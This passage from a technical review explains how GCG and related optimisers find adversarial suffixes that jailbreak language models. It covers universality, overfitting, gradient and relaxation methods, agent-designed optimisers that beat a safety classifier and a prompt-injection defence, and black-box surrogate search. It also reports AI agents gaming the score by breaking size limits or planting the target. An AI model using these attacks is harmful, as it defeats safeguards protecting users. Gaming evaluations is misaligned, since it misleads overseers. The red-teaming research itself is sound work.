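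Testing all the candidates on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because a hard request raises every candidate's loss and largely cancels out of the difference. If two candidates each get their own random 50 prompts, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.30. If they share the same 50 and their losses have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.13. Lapid and colleagues drew a separate subset for each candidate, so they did not get this benefit. (They scored answers by their similarity to a target text, which has a different scale, so the figures here illustrate the effect and don't describe their runs.)

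Noise also makes the winning candidate look better than it is. Suppose ten candidates all have a true expected loss of 2.0. Their sample means will scatter around 2.0, and the search will pick the lowest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of ten means is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true loss. The winner would appear to have a loss of about 0.97 with 5 prompts and 1.67 with 50.

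The effect grows with the number of candidates, reaching about 3 standard errors for the 512 that GCG compares at each step. In practice it is smaller for a single GCG step, because the candidates differ by only one token and are tested on the same prompts, so they share most of their error.

When each evaluation uses a new subset of prompts, a string that scored well by chance is soon tested on other requests, and its score returns to normal. If the training prompts are fixed, however, the string keeps its good score, and each further step can add another small gain that is also due to chance. After hundreds of steps, the string may suit those 25 requests much better than requests in general. This is overfitting, and the training loss doesn't show it.

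Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a string has overfitted to the sampled ones, but the estimate is no longer fair if the experimenter also uses those prompts to choose a string or decide when to stop. *LARGO* tests its string on separate requests after every round and stops once the success rate reaches a threshold. A success rate measured on those same requests will be slightly too high, because the search is more likely to stop on a lucky round. Reporting the best held-out score among several finished strings introduces the same bias. In both cases, the experimenter can avoid it by measuring the final success rate on a further set of requests, used only once.

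### Success on new requests

Two studies report how a string performed on both its training prompts and held-out ones. Zou and colleagues tried to overcome refusal. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, had a harmless goal, making the model answer English questions in German. Akar kept GCG's token search but replaced the token-forcing loss with one that compares the model's internal activations with those that result from adding a "German" direction to them. The search summed this loss over 20 prompts.

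| Study | Model | Success on training prompts | Success on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 100% of 25 | 98% of 100 |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% of 25 | 84% of 100 |
| Akar | Gemma-2-2B | 90% of 20 | 73.3% of 30 |
| Akar | Qwen3-1.7B | 95% of 20 | 80% of 30 |
| Akar | Llama-3.2-3B | 95% of 20 | 96.7% of 30 |

The four-point drop for Llama-2-7B-Chat is not evidence of overfitting, because one request among the 25 training prompts accounts for four points. The 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 90% for the held-out rate and about 70% to 96% for the training rate. The experiment is still too small to rule out modest overfitting.

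These intervals account only for the choice of test requests. GCG also makes random choices as it searches, so another run would produce a different string with a different success rate. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis collected published GCG results for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench and found rates from 23.7% to 88%. They attribute the spread mainly to GCG's randomness, but some of it must come from differences in method. For example, Zou and colleagues measured the 88% rate on their training prompts. Even so, the spread is much wider than the interval of 76% to 90%, so the interval around one string's score is a poor guide to the next search's success rate.

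Akar's results are weak evidence of some overfitting. Across the three models, the strings worked in 56 of 60 training cases (93%) and 75 of 90 held-out cases (83%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, and the whole gap comes from two of the models.

Another experiment in the thesis shows that strings with similar training loss can differ in how well they generalise. Halfway through a search on Gemma-2-2B, Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite the gibberish string as fluent text, then let the search continue. The final loss was similar to that of the ordinary search, but success on held-out prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. The improvement may be specific to this target, because a readable instruction to answer in German makes sense after any question, while developers train models to resist instructions not to refuse.

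On newer models, the main problem may be that the search fails altogether. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis repeated the design with 25 training prompts and 100 held-out ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the GCG string worked on about 7% of the held-out requests, little better than using no string. The rate was similar on all 495 requests outside the training set, so the choice of test requests does not explain the low rate. A stronger search might do better. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used strings of 10 tokens, where Zou and colleagues used 20, and they stopped a search after 100 steps without progress.

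A low held-out rate can mean that the string overfitted its training prompts or that it never worked on them either. More training prompts would help with overfitting but would only make a failing search harder. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) gives a clear case of a failing search in prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document make a model abandon its user's task. Each search had 10 training samples, and the test used 500 samples from a different dataset. Against a defended version of Llama-3-8B, Checkpoint-GCG, a variant of GCG that works through versions of the model saved during training, succeeded 75.3% of the time. Standard GCG succeeded 0% of the time, even with Checkpoint-GCG's larger computing budget. Ten samples were therefore enough for a good enough search to find a string that generalised to new data.

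Averaging the loss over several requests can produce a string that works more often than strings optimised for individual requests. Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the resulting strings worked on 56% of them. A single string optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84% of requests not used in the search. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw the same pattern and suggest that a string optimised on one request overfits to it.

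The experimenters tested each of those strings on the request used to find it, so overfitting in the usual sense can't explain their worse results. The strings may instead fit the target opening too closely. A search on one request can find a peculiar way to make "Sure, here is" likely without getting the model to answer. A string that has to produce 25 different openings has fewer such shortcuts. But the 25-prompt search also used far more computation, which alone might explain its better result.

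### Strings found on a single request

A string optimised on a single request can also generalise, as did the strongest of the 1,200 that Ben-Tov and colleagues made this way for Gemma2-2B. Those strings came from only 300 searches, each on a different request, with extra strings taken from intermediate steps. Several of the strongest may therefore be similar strings from one unusually successful search, and we can't tell from the results how often a new search would produce a string that strong.

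The same team also compared the two approaches using equal compute. They ran GCG once on 10 requests together and once on each request separately, with three random seeds per model, and measured the universality of every string.

| Model | Average universality of single-request strings | Seeds in which at least one of them beat the averaged string |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 2 of 3 |
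| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 3 of 3 |

On Qwen2.5, about a third of the single-request strings beat the averaged one, so averaging was not worth the extra computation. On Gemma2, the averaged string always did better. The Llama-3.1 result probably matters less because the averaged string must often have been very weak. More than a third of the single-request strings beat it, even though they worked on only 2.1% of requests on average. Three seeds per model are too few to support a general rule.

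The single-request approach gives the attacker ten chances to produce a good string, compared with one for averaging. The attacker then has to test the ten strings on other requests to find the best, which takes only 500 answers for 50 requests. The attacker therefore still needs a sample of requests, but can use it after the search to choose among finished strings instead of at every step. The winner's score will be slightly too high for the reason given above, so the attacker needs to measure its universality again on new requests.

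Strings with a higher final loss on their original request generalised better in a test that Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran while developing a defence, reported in *AnchorRep*. They took 15 strings, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 29 unrelated requests to Mistral-7B. The strings worked 51.3% of the time overall. Those with a final loss of at least 1.5 worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. The most universal string worked on 93.1% of the requests, although its loss of 2.04 would usually count as a failed search. The researchers suggest that a long search fits the string to the wording of its one request, while a less optimised string keeps a more general effect.

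The evidence for this is thin. The three percentages are consistent only if 3 of the 15 strings were in the high-loss group. One of those strings was the 93.1% string, and the other two averaged 60%, so without it the gap shrinks from 25 points to 14. The losses are also hard to compare because the strings came from searches on five different models. A loss of 2.0 may represent a lot of progress on a model that refuses firmly and very little on a lenient one.

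Wertheizer and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, which points slightly the other way. They ran GCG on Mistral-7B for different numbers of steps on the same 10 requests, then tried the strings on 8 other requests. Between 10 steps and 500, the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06, and success on the other requests rose from 30% (24 of 80 tests) to 36% (29 of 80), a difference that could easily be chance. Together, the two experiments suggest that a string's loss on its own request is a poor guide to its success on others, but they don't show that a higher loss is better.

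A success rate of 30% after ten steps is surprisingly high, since the string has barely changed from its starting point. Mistral-7B may answer some of these requests with no string, or with almost any gibberish attached. The results by topic support this explanation. Strings optimised on cybercrime requests worked on 48% of cybercrime requests, 79% of requests about other illegal acts and 100% of misinformation requests. Strings from three of the other four topics also reached 100% on misinformation. The topic of the request being answered seems to matter more than the topic used in the search, as we would expect if some requests were easy. Subtracting the success rate without a string would show how much the strings add.

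On other models, strings optimised on a single request transferred to other requests much less often. Wertheizer and colleagues report success rates on unrelated requests of 5.3% for Qwen-1.5-14B and under 1% for both Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. The Llama-3-8B result is unsurprising, because GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests there even with a separate search for each one. On Vicuna-7B, however, separate searches succeeded 86% of the time, so GCG usually found a string that worked on its own request, but those strings hardly ever worked on others. On the same model, the string that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of new ones.

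This is the best evidence that averaging can be necessary, but the results are not directly comparable because the two teams used different judges, and Wertheizer and colleagues checked many of their results by hand. If the strings they tried on Vicuna came from several models, as in their Mistral experiment, some of the failures would reflect poor transfer between models. Running the equal-compute comparison on Vicuna, with every string optimised on Vicuna, would distinguish between these explanations.

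## White-box search with gradients

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent: they calculate how the loss responds to each of the model's weights, move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. An attacker with white-box access can run the same calculation on the input instead of the weights. This works well on images. It also lowers the loss on text, but the resulting input usually doesn't correspond to any actual text.

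### Why ordinary gradient descent fails

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The rest of the network takes only these vectors as input and would accept any others. An attacker can therefore start from the embeddings of "blick dorp wug" and adjust them freely.

Akar did this on the harmless task of making a model answer in German, replacing the string's 20 tokens with 20 adjustable vectors. The vectors worked on 96.7% of the held-out prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 73.3% and 80% for strings of real tokens. The models could evidently be steered that reliably, and restricting the string to real tokens lowered the success rate by 13 to 23 percentage points.

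The restriction matters because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has only 32,000 embeddings, and almost every point between them corresponds to no token. An attacker can feed such points to a model on their own machine but can't type them into a chat window. The vectors also can't be reused on a model with embeddings of a different size, as Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*.

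One fix is to replace each vector with the nearest real token once the optimisation is finished. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made a well-trained prompt much worse. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) attributes the problem to the final conversion, which loses precision gained during the search. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) describes an earlier method whose optimised embeddings could not be turned into a usable suffix.

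Another approach is to round to the nearest token after every step. But if the nearest other token is one unit away and each step moves the vector 0.1 units, rounding returns it to where it started every time. Larger steps reach other tokens, but the gradient gives little information about those tokens because it describes only the area immediately around the starting point. Wen and colleagues found that this approach could need extensive tuning to avoid getting stuck.

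### One step of GCG

GCG keeps the string as real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest swaps. To do so, it writes each token as a "one-hot" vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, holding a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Swapping a token changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The gradient estimates the effect as if those entries could change gradually. Let $g_{i,v}$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token $v$ at position $i$. Then

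$$L(s_{i \to v}) \approx L(s) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the current token at position $i$ and $s_{i \to v}$ is the string with $v$ in its place. At any one position the last term is the same for every $v$, so the tokens with the most negative $g_{i,v}$ look best.

Each step in the algorithm that Zou and colleagues published goes as follows:

1. Compute $g_{i,v}$ for every token at every position, which takes one pass forward through the model and one back.
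2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative values.
3. Make 512 copies of the string. In each, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the exact loss of all 512 copies.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from it.

For a universal string, the gradients and losses are summed over the training prompts. The search is "greedy" because it takes the best swap among the candidates at each step without looking ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

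With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. The shortlists cut these to 5,120, and the search tries 512 of them, or one in 1,250 of all possible swaps. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so computing the gradient in step 1 takes about as much compute as three of the 512 evaluations in step 4, yet it gives an estimate for all 640,000 swaps.

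The published algorithm replaces the current string with the candidate that has the lowest loss, without checking that it improves on the current one. If all 512 swaps raise the loss, the search still takes the one that raises it least.

Implementations also have to check that the string produces the same tokens after being converted to text, because a chat service receives text and splits it into tokens itself. If the search puts the token "bl" before "ick", the service may treat "blick" as a single token with a different effect. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG therefore drops any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back, unless every candidate changes.

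### When the gradient's first choice is wrong

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, "blick", "dorp", "wug" and "fip", and the string is one token long. The goal is to make a model begin its answer with "Custard". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each embedding be a single number $z$, and let the loss be

$$L(z) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(z-1)^2$$

The string is currently "blick", at $z = 0$. Its loss is 1.5, so "Custard" has a probability of 22%. The slope of the loss there is −1, so the gradient's estimate of the loss for any other token is $1.5 - z$.

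| Replace "blick" with | Position $z$ | Estimated loss | Actual loss | Actual probability of "Custard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wug" | 3 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 5% |
| "dorp" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| "fip" | −2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.4% |

Ranking by gradient puts "wug" first, with an estimated loss of −1.5. That value is impossible, because a negative loss would mean a probability above 1. The estimate follows a straight line from "blick", but the real curve turns upwards long before "wug". Choosing "wug" on the estimate alone would cut the probability of "Custard" from 22% to 5%. GCG with a shortlist of two would test both "wug" and "dorp" and keep "dorp", which has the lower loss.

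*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of GCG's ranking. The estimate multiplies a token's distance by its alignment with the negative gradient, so a distant token can outrank a closer one that is better aligned. TAO-Attack filters tokens by direction first and then considers distance.

On real models the ranking is noisy too. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested it while looking for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma-2-2B, a harmless use of the same search. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and measured the actual effect of each swap. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also undervalued some helpful tokens, many of them punctuation and formatting marks. This suggests that testing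 a large batch is worthwhile, since most of the shortlist is mediocre but a few swaps are very good.

Because the exact losses decide which swap to make, the gradient doesn't have to be right. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this by predicting GCG's gradient instead of computing it, which saves the backward pass. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimisers on four open models with the same computing budget, ranking them by the lowest loss each reached. One optimiser, RAL, replaces the gradient with random numbers but otherwise works like a GCG variant called PAL. RAL's average rank was about 5, close to GCG's 4.5.

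The gradient still helps. PAL, which differs from RAL only in using the real gradient, had an average rank of about 3, and the difference between their average ranks is larger than the 1.48 required for significance. But a search can achieve most of the performance without the gradient, by proposing swaps at random and measuring their effects exactly.

Exact measurement requires a loss that is quick to compute and tracks success. In a small student-scale experiment, Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tried GCG on LLaDA, a model that fills in its whole answer in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. Because such a model can't give the probability of a target in one pass, the loss is an average over random maskings of the target, with 128 model calls recommended per evaluation. Searches for a suffix mostly failed. In one example, where the search altered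 words of the request itself, the only one of ten candidates that worked had the third-highest loss. The researchers ran short searches with small batches on 50 prompts, so a stronger search might do better.

### Coordinate search and continuous relaxation

Optimisers that swap real tokens are called coordinate search methods. HotFlip (2018), an early example, uses the gradient's estimate to choose swaps, and it came last by a significant margin in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. AutoPrompt added a shortlist of candidate swaps and evaluates them exactly, but it tests only one position per step. A shortlist of 256 gives it at most 256 swaps to choose from, and the step achieves nothing if that position already holds a good token. GCG spreads its 512 tests over all 20 positions, about 26 at each, and takes the best swap it tested.

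Most later methods in this family keep GCG's procedure but change how it picks candidates. MAC uses momentum, averaging the gradient over recent steps so that one noisy gradient has less influence. PAL slightly changes the sampling, and I-GCG can change several positions in one step.

The other family, continuous relaxation, lets each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and settles on real tokens later. GBDA, published in 2021 for attacks on text classifiers, gives every token at every position an adjustable score $\theta_{i,v}$. It converts the scores into weights with the "Gumbel-softmax" formula

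$$w_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_{i,v} + u_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\big((\theta_{i,v'} + u_{i,v'})/\tau\big)}$$

where $u_{i,v}$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, and gradient descent adjusts the scores. A low temperature pushes nearly all the weight onto one token, so the blend resembles real text. As *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes, the noise is there so that GBDA can train on random samples. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) had already used the same formula to attack text models, drawing real tokens from the final distribution at the end.

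The "Custard" example shows that a blend can have a lower loss than either of its tokens. Two thirds "blick" and one third "wug" gives $z = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$, which has the lowest possible loss, 1.0. Taking the heavier token returns the string to "blick", with its original loss of 1.5. Drawing a token at random by weight would give "wug", with a loss of 3.0, a third of the time.

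Wen and colleagues proposed PEZ, which prevents rounding from undoing small steps. It stores an unrounded vector, rounds a copy to the nearest token, computes the gradient at that token and applies it to the stored vector, so small steps accumulate. In the example, a vector that moves 0.1 per step goes from 0 to 0.6 in six steps, and its nearest token becomes "dorp". Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to recover a text prompt from an image, and it did well on that task. On one image collection, its 8-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity, against 0.707 for a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of artists' names and stock phrases.

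Projected gradient descent takes ordinary gradient steps on the token weights and, after each step, moves them to the nearest values that are non-negative and add up to 1. ADC, a method from 2024, starts with each position spread over many tokens and allows fewer as the model predicts more of the target correctly. Both are meant to keep the change from the final rounding small.

### Comparing the optimisers

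In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared four optimisers on a task harder than getting a model to agree. For each of 100 strings, typically about 16 tokens long, each optimiser ran a separate search to make the model output that string exactly. Scoring the outputs doesn't require a judge, so the test avoids the problems with judges.

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents redesigned the optimiser, later compared 33 published methods at equal compute. The targets were random sequences of tokens, so no method could use the meaning of the text as a shortcut. The last column of the table gives the average loss that *Claudini* reports over five models.

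| Method | Family | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Loss on random targets, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Coordinate search | 88% | 57% | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Coordinate search | 25% | 3% | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 0% | 0% | 11.0 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 0% | 0% | 11.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | Relaxation | Not tested | Not tested | 4.44 |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is much larger here than on ordinary requests. When each ordinary request had its own search, GCG succeeded on 99% and AutoPrompt on 95% against Vicuna-7B, compared with 56% and 45% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even a weak optimiser usually succeeds when the model is lenient and only has to begin by agreeing.

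The 2023 test was not quite fair to the relaxation methods. GBDA and PEZ each worked on 16 strings at once, which takes roughly 48 evaluations per step, while GCG used more than 500. But both still did poorly with the extra compute in *Claudini*, and Ben-Tov and Sharif, who also matched compute, found both near the bottom. Relaxation itself is not the problem, since projected gradient descent, which also uses it, tied with GCG. ADC's average loss of 4.47 was about the same as theirs, but its results varied widely by model. On Gemma-2-2B its loss was 0.27 against GCG's 1.78, while on Llama-2-7B it was 6.63 against 4.15.

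Rankings of closely related methods are less reliable. PAL came first in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, but a variant from the same 2024 paper, listed in *Claudini* as GCG++, did worse than plain GCG, with a loss of 6.83. The two tests used different models and targets, and small differences in implementation can greatly affect results, as the history of AutoPrompt and GCG shows.

*Claudini* used Optuna, a standard program for choosing an algorithm's numerical settings, to tune the 25 best methods. Tuned GCG reached an average loss of 3.26, the same as untuned TAO-Attack and close to the best untuned method's 3.23. A paper that compares its new optimiser with untuned GCG may therefore be measuring little more than the benefit of tuning.

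To test the other parts of an attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif fixed the optimiser and changed one component at a time. They measured the universality of the resulting suffixes on 100 held-out requests to Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the stock agreeable opening with an answer written by a version of the model that no longer refuses multiplied median universality by more than 1.5. Changing the form of the loss brought no consistent gain. Their comparison of optimisers by loss is still relevant to jailbreaks, because it closely matched the ranking by harmfulness of the answers (rank correlation 0.90).

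### Optimisers designed by AI agents

In *Claudini*, the agents wrote algorithms that searched for the strings. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's coding tool. It had code for the 33 published methods, their results, and a program that scored any new method. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it on a cluster and used the score to plan the next attempt. People stepped in only when an agent got stuck or began to game the score.

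Every method had the same budget of arithmetic operations, so no optimiser could gain an advantage by running longer. The final tests allowed between $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per attack. For comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif estimate that one original GCG run on their models took about $3 \times 10^{17}$.

One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that reads a policy and a message and decides whether the message breaks the policy. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded if the classifier passed the request as safe.

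In another experiment, the agent worked on random target sequences with three small models. The table gives the losses for both experiments, with the random-target losses measured on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Experiment | Method | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard model | I-GCG, the best published method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| Safeguard model | Agent's best, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
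| Safeguard model | Agent's best, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Random targets | Best published method after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 | Not measured |
| Random targets | Agent's best | 0.12 | 0.26 | Not measured |

On the safeguard model, I-GCG had the lower training loss but did much worse on new requests. I-GCG existed before the experiment, so nobody could have fitted it to the training request. That request may have been easy for I-GCG, and one request is not enough to rank optimisers.

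Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 80% and 47.5%. With 40 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 65% to 90% and 33% to 63%. The 80% is probably a little high because the researchers reported the version that scored best on those same 40 requests, though I-GCG was also the best of 33. The first run is less certain because an appendix lists a success rate of 40% for its best method, not 75%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

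These percentages measure how well the algorithm works on new requests. They don't measure universality, because the algorithm searched for a separate string for each request and nobody tested whether one string would work on all 40.

The methods from the random-target experiment also worked on a model that the agent had never used. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attack had to make it print a harmless word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-designed method succeeded in all 50 cases (100%), compared with 82% for the best tuned method from the literature. The search worked directly on tokens and did not check that they would stay the same when converted to text and back. Some strings might therefore fail if an attacker had to type them, so 100% is the rate for an attacker who can feed tokens directly into the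 model.

The improvement was also uneven across models. Two agent-designed methods tied for the lowest average loss on held-out random targets, at 1.85 over five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned published method. But on Llama-2-7B both did worse than tuned GCG, with losses of 4.17 and 4.49 against 3.05. Llama-2-7B was one of the three models used in development, so the poor result was not a failure to generalize to a new model.

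Most of the progress came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. The methods that did best on random targets combined ADC with a way of rescaling gradients that earlier researchers had used with GCG. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, arrived at this combination independently. Results were much worse without the library. With only GCG and internet access, Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it.

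The agents also exploited the scoring. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the string beyond the permitted size, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each search from the previous best string. The training loss fell to 0.03, but the gain did not carry over to held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found that its string was long enough to hold the whole target, so it put the target in the starting string. This is a legitimate way to lower the loss, but it does not improve the optimiser. The researchers excluded these versions from their main results.

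The paper concludes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed in this way. It reports no fundamentally new algorithm, and suggests that letting agents run smaller experiments, instead of a complete attack each time, might produce one. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get the search improving again after it stalled. For example, one method randomly changes a few tokens of the best string found so far and continues from there.

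### Many short runs or one long run

A greedy search needs such an escape because it can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even though a very different string would be much better. Where it gets stuck depends partly on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same text, the final scores typically differed by 20% of the highest score found in ordinary text. Starting from fluent text gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

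If luck matters this much, several short runs may be better than one long one. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breadth Beats Depth* by dividing 500 GCG steps among several runs instead of using them all in one. They ran GCG ten times for 30 steps each, continued the four most promising strings for another 50 steps each, and picked the best of all fourteen results. They optimised one suffix on 20 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on a standard set of 200.

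Success rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, but the method changed two things at once. GCG normally prefers the string with the lowest average loss, which can be low even when the string fails on many requests. Xiao and colleagues therefore also considered the average over the hardest half of the requests, and they favoured strings with a low loss on as many requests as possible. The new rule can be used to choose which strings to continue and to choose the final string, and the next table separates these two uses for GCG and two of its variants. The middle column uses the new rule for the first choice and the average loss for the second.

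| Base method | One long run | Short runs, new rule for continuing only | Short runs, new rule for both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 82.7% |

For GCG, about two thirds of the gain came from changing how the winning string was picked, which is separate from running more searches. For the other two methods, the share was between a third and two fifths. Xiao and colleagues did not report short runs that used the ordinary rule both to choose which strings to continue and to pick the winner, which would show the effect of breadth alone. The closest test used the ordinary rule for the first choice and the new rule for the second. It gave 62.8% for GJO, slightly worse than one long run.

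An experiment that fixed the total at 500 steps and varied the number of starting runs provides better evidence for breadth. Starting with several runs generally produced suffixes that succeeded more often on seven other models than starting with one. The benefit did not grow steadily and often peaked at around ten runs. With a fixed total, each additional run leaves fewer steps for continuing the good ones.

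The search time for GCG also fell, from 471 minutes to 195. This is hard to explain, because the number of steps was the same, and it may only mean that some runs were done in parallel. In a second set of experiments, with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat in place of Llama-2, GCG improved less, from 70.5% to 81.0%, and GJO barely changed, from 71.5% to 72.5%. According to the paper's note to that table, the standard deviations are placeholders, so readers cannot tell whether a one-point difference is meaningful.

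## Black-box search with a numerical score

Each step of GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then compares the candidates' exact losses. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, pointed out that only the shortlisting needs the model's weights. The comparison needs only each candidate's loss, which an attacker can calculate from the target's probabilities if the target returns them. An attacker with score-based access can therefore keep the exact comparison but needs another way to choose the candidates.

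### A surrogate model as the filter

An attacker can choose candidates with a surrogate model on their own machine. Testing a candidate there uses no queries to the target, so the attacker can test many and send only the most promising ones. The attacker then uses the target's scores to decide which candidate to keep.

Suppose the string "blick dorp wug" has a loss of 2.6 on the cooking assistant, and the search proposes four swaps:

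| Candidate | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "blick dorp fip" | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| "tarn dorp wug" | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| "blick olu wug" | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| "blick dorp olu" | 3.3 | 3.4 |

An attacker who relied on the surrogate alone would choose "blick dorp fip", which does worse on the assistant than the current string. If the attacker instead tests the surrogate's top two candidates on the assistant, they find that "tarn dorp wug" is better and keep it. They miss "blick olu wug", which is better still but would take a third query to find. The surrogate only has to rank candidates better than chance, because a bad candidate uses one query and is then discarded.

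Hayase and colleagues measured the benefit on open models, with Vicuna-7B as the target and Vicuna-13B, a larger model from the same family, as the surrogate. They ran a separate search for each of 574 harmful sentences and counted a success only if the target produced that exact sentence. Strings that GCG optimised on the surrogate alone succeeded 0% of the time. Adding queries to the target during the search raised this to 39%. When the target served as its own surrogate, the rate was 79%, so the mismatch between the two models roughly halved the success rate.

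The 39% required a large search budget of up to 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. It applies to strings that were each optimized for one exact target string, not to universal strings, and the researchers did not test whether any of them worked for a second target. Reproducing a whole sentence word for word is much harder than agreeing to a request, so the 0% does not mean that ordinary jailbreak strings never transfer.

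Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, used a surrogate in a similar way on ordinary requests. Their paper is the source of the PAL and RAL optimisers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. PAL uses the surrogate's gradients to choose 128 candidates, narrows them to 32 using the surrogate's loss, and scores those on the target. It drew harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 48% of 50 requests, with Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and at most 25,000 queries per request, about a tenth of the loss evaluations in a standard GCG run. Two of the researchers read the answers and counted a request as a success if any step of the search had produced a harmful one, so the 48% reflects many tries per request. Fine-tuning the surrogate to imitate the target did not help on Llama-2, where the rate with fine-tuning was 42%.

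A surrogate can be quite unlike the target. If it only scores complete candidates, it can even use a different vocabulary, because the same text can be retokenized for each model. It also doesn't need to have learned to refuse. Against a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Hayase and colleagues used a Mistral model with no safety training as the filter. They considered it unsuitable for pure transfer, but with queries added, the search produced the exact target sentence in 86% of cases for at most 20 cents each. Part of this success came from the starting string, which the researchers had designed for the target sentence. It worked in 28% of cases before any search, and in a trial with random starting strings, the search succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

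### Random substitution

An attacker without a useful surrogate can propose token swaps at random and use the target's scores to choose among them. This takes more queries than a gradient-guided search because more of the proposals are useless. The number of extra queries depends on how much the gradient would have raised the chance of proposing a useful swap.

If a proportion $p$ of the proposed swaps would lower the loss, the number of proposals $n$ that gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them is

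$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Suppose that 1% of random swaps help and that the gradient's shortlist raises this to 2%. For a 99% chance of finding a helpful swap, the attacker then needs 459 random proposals or 228 from the shortlist. If the gradient instead raised the proportion from 0.01% to 50%, the attacker would need about 46,000 random proposals or 7 from the shortlist, and random search would be impractical. Score-based search is practical because the gradient's estimates are unreliable for most tokens, so an attacker loses little by doing without them.

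Hayase and colleagues made GCG about twice as query-efficient on Vicuna-7B by concentrating each step's tests on the most promising position in the string. When they removed the gradient from this improved version, it still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. If that means 30% fewer queries, the improved search needed about 50 queries with the gradient and 70 without it for every 100 the original needed.

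Sitawarin and colleagues did a similar test with GCG++, an improved GCG. After 1,000 steps, it made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its answer with the target text on 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%. Most of the improvement on this model came from slightly changing the target text to match how Llama-2 normally starts its answers, so choosing a good target mattered more than having the gradient.

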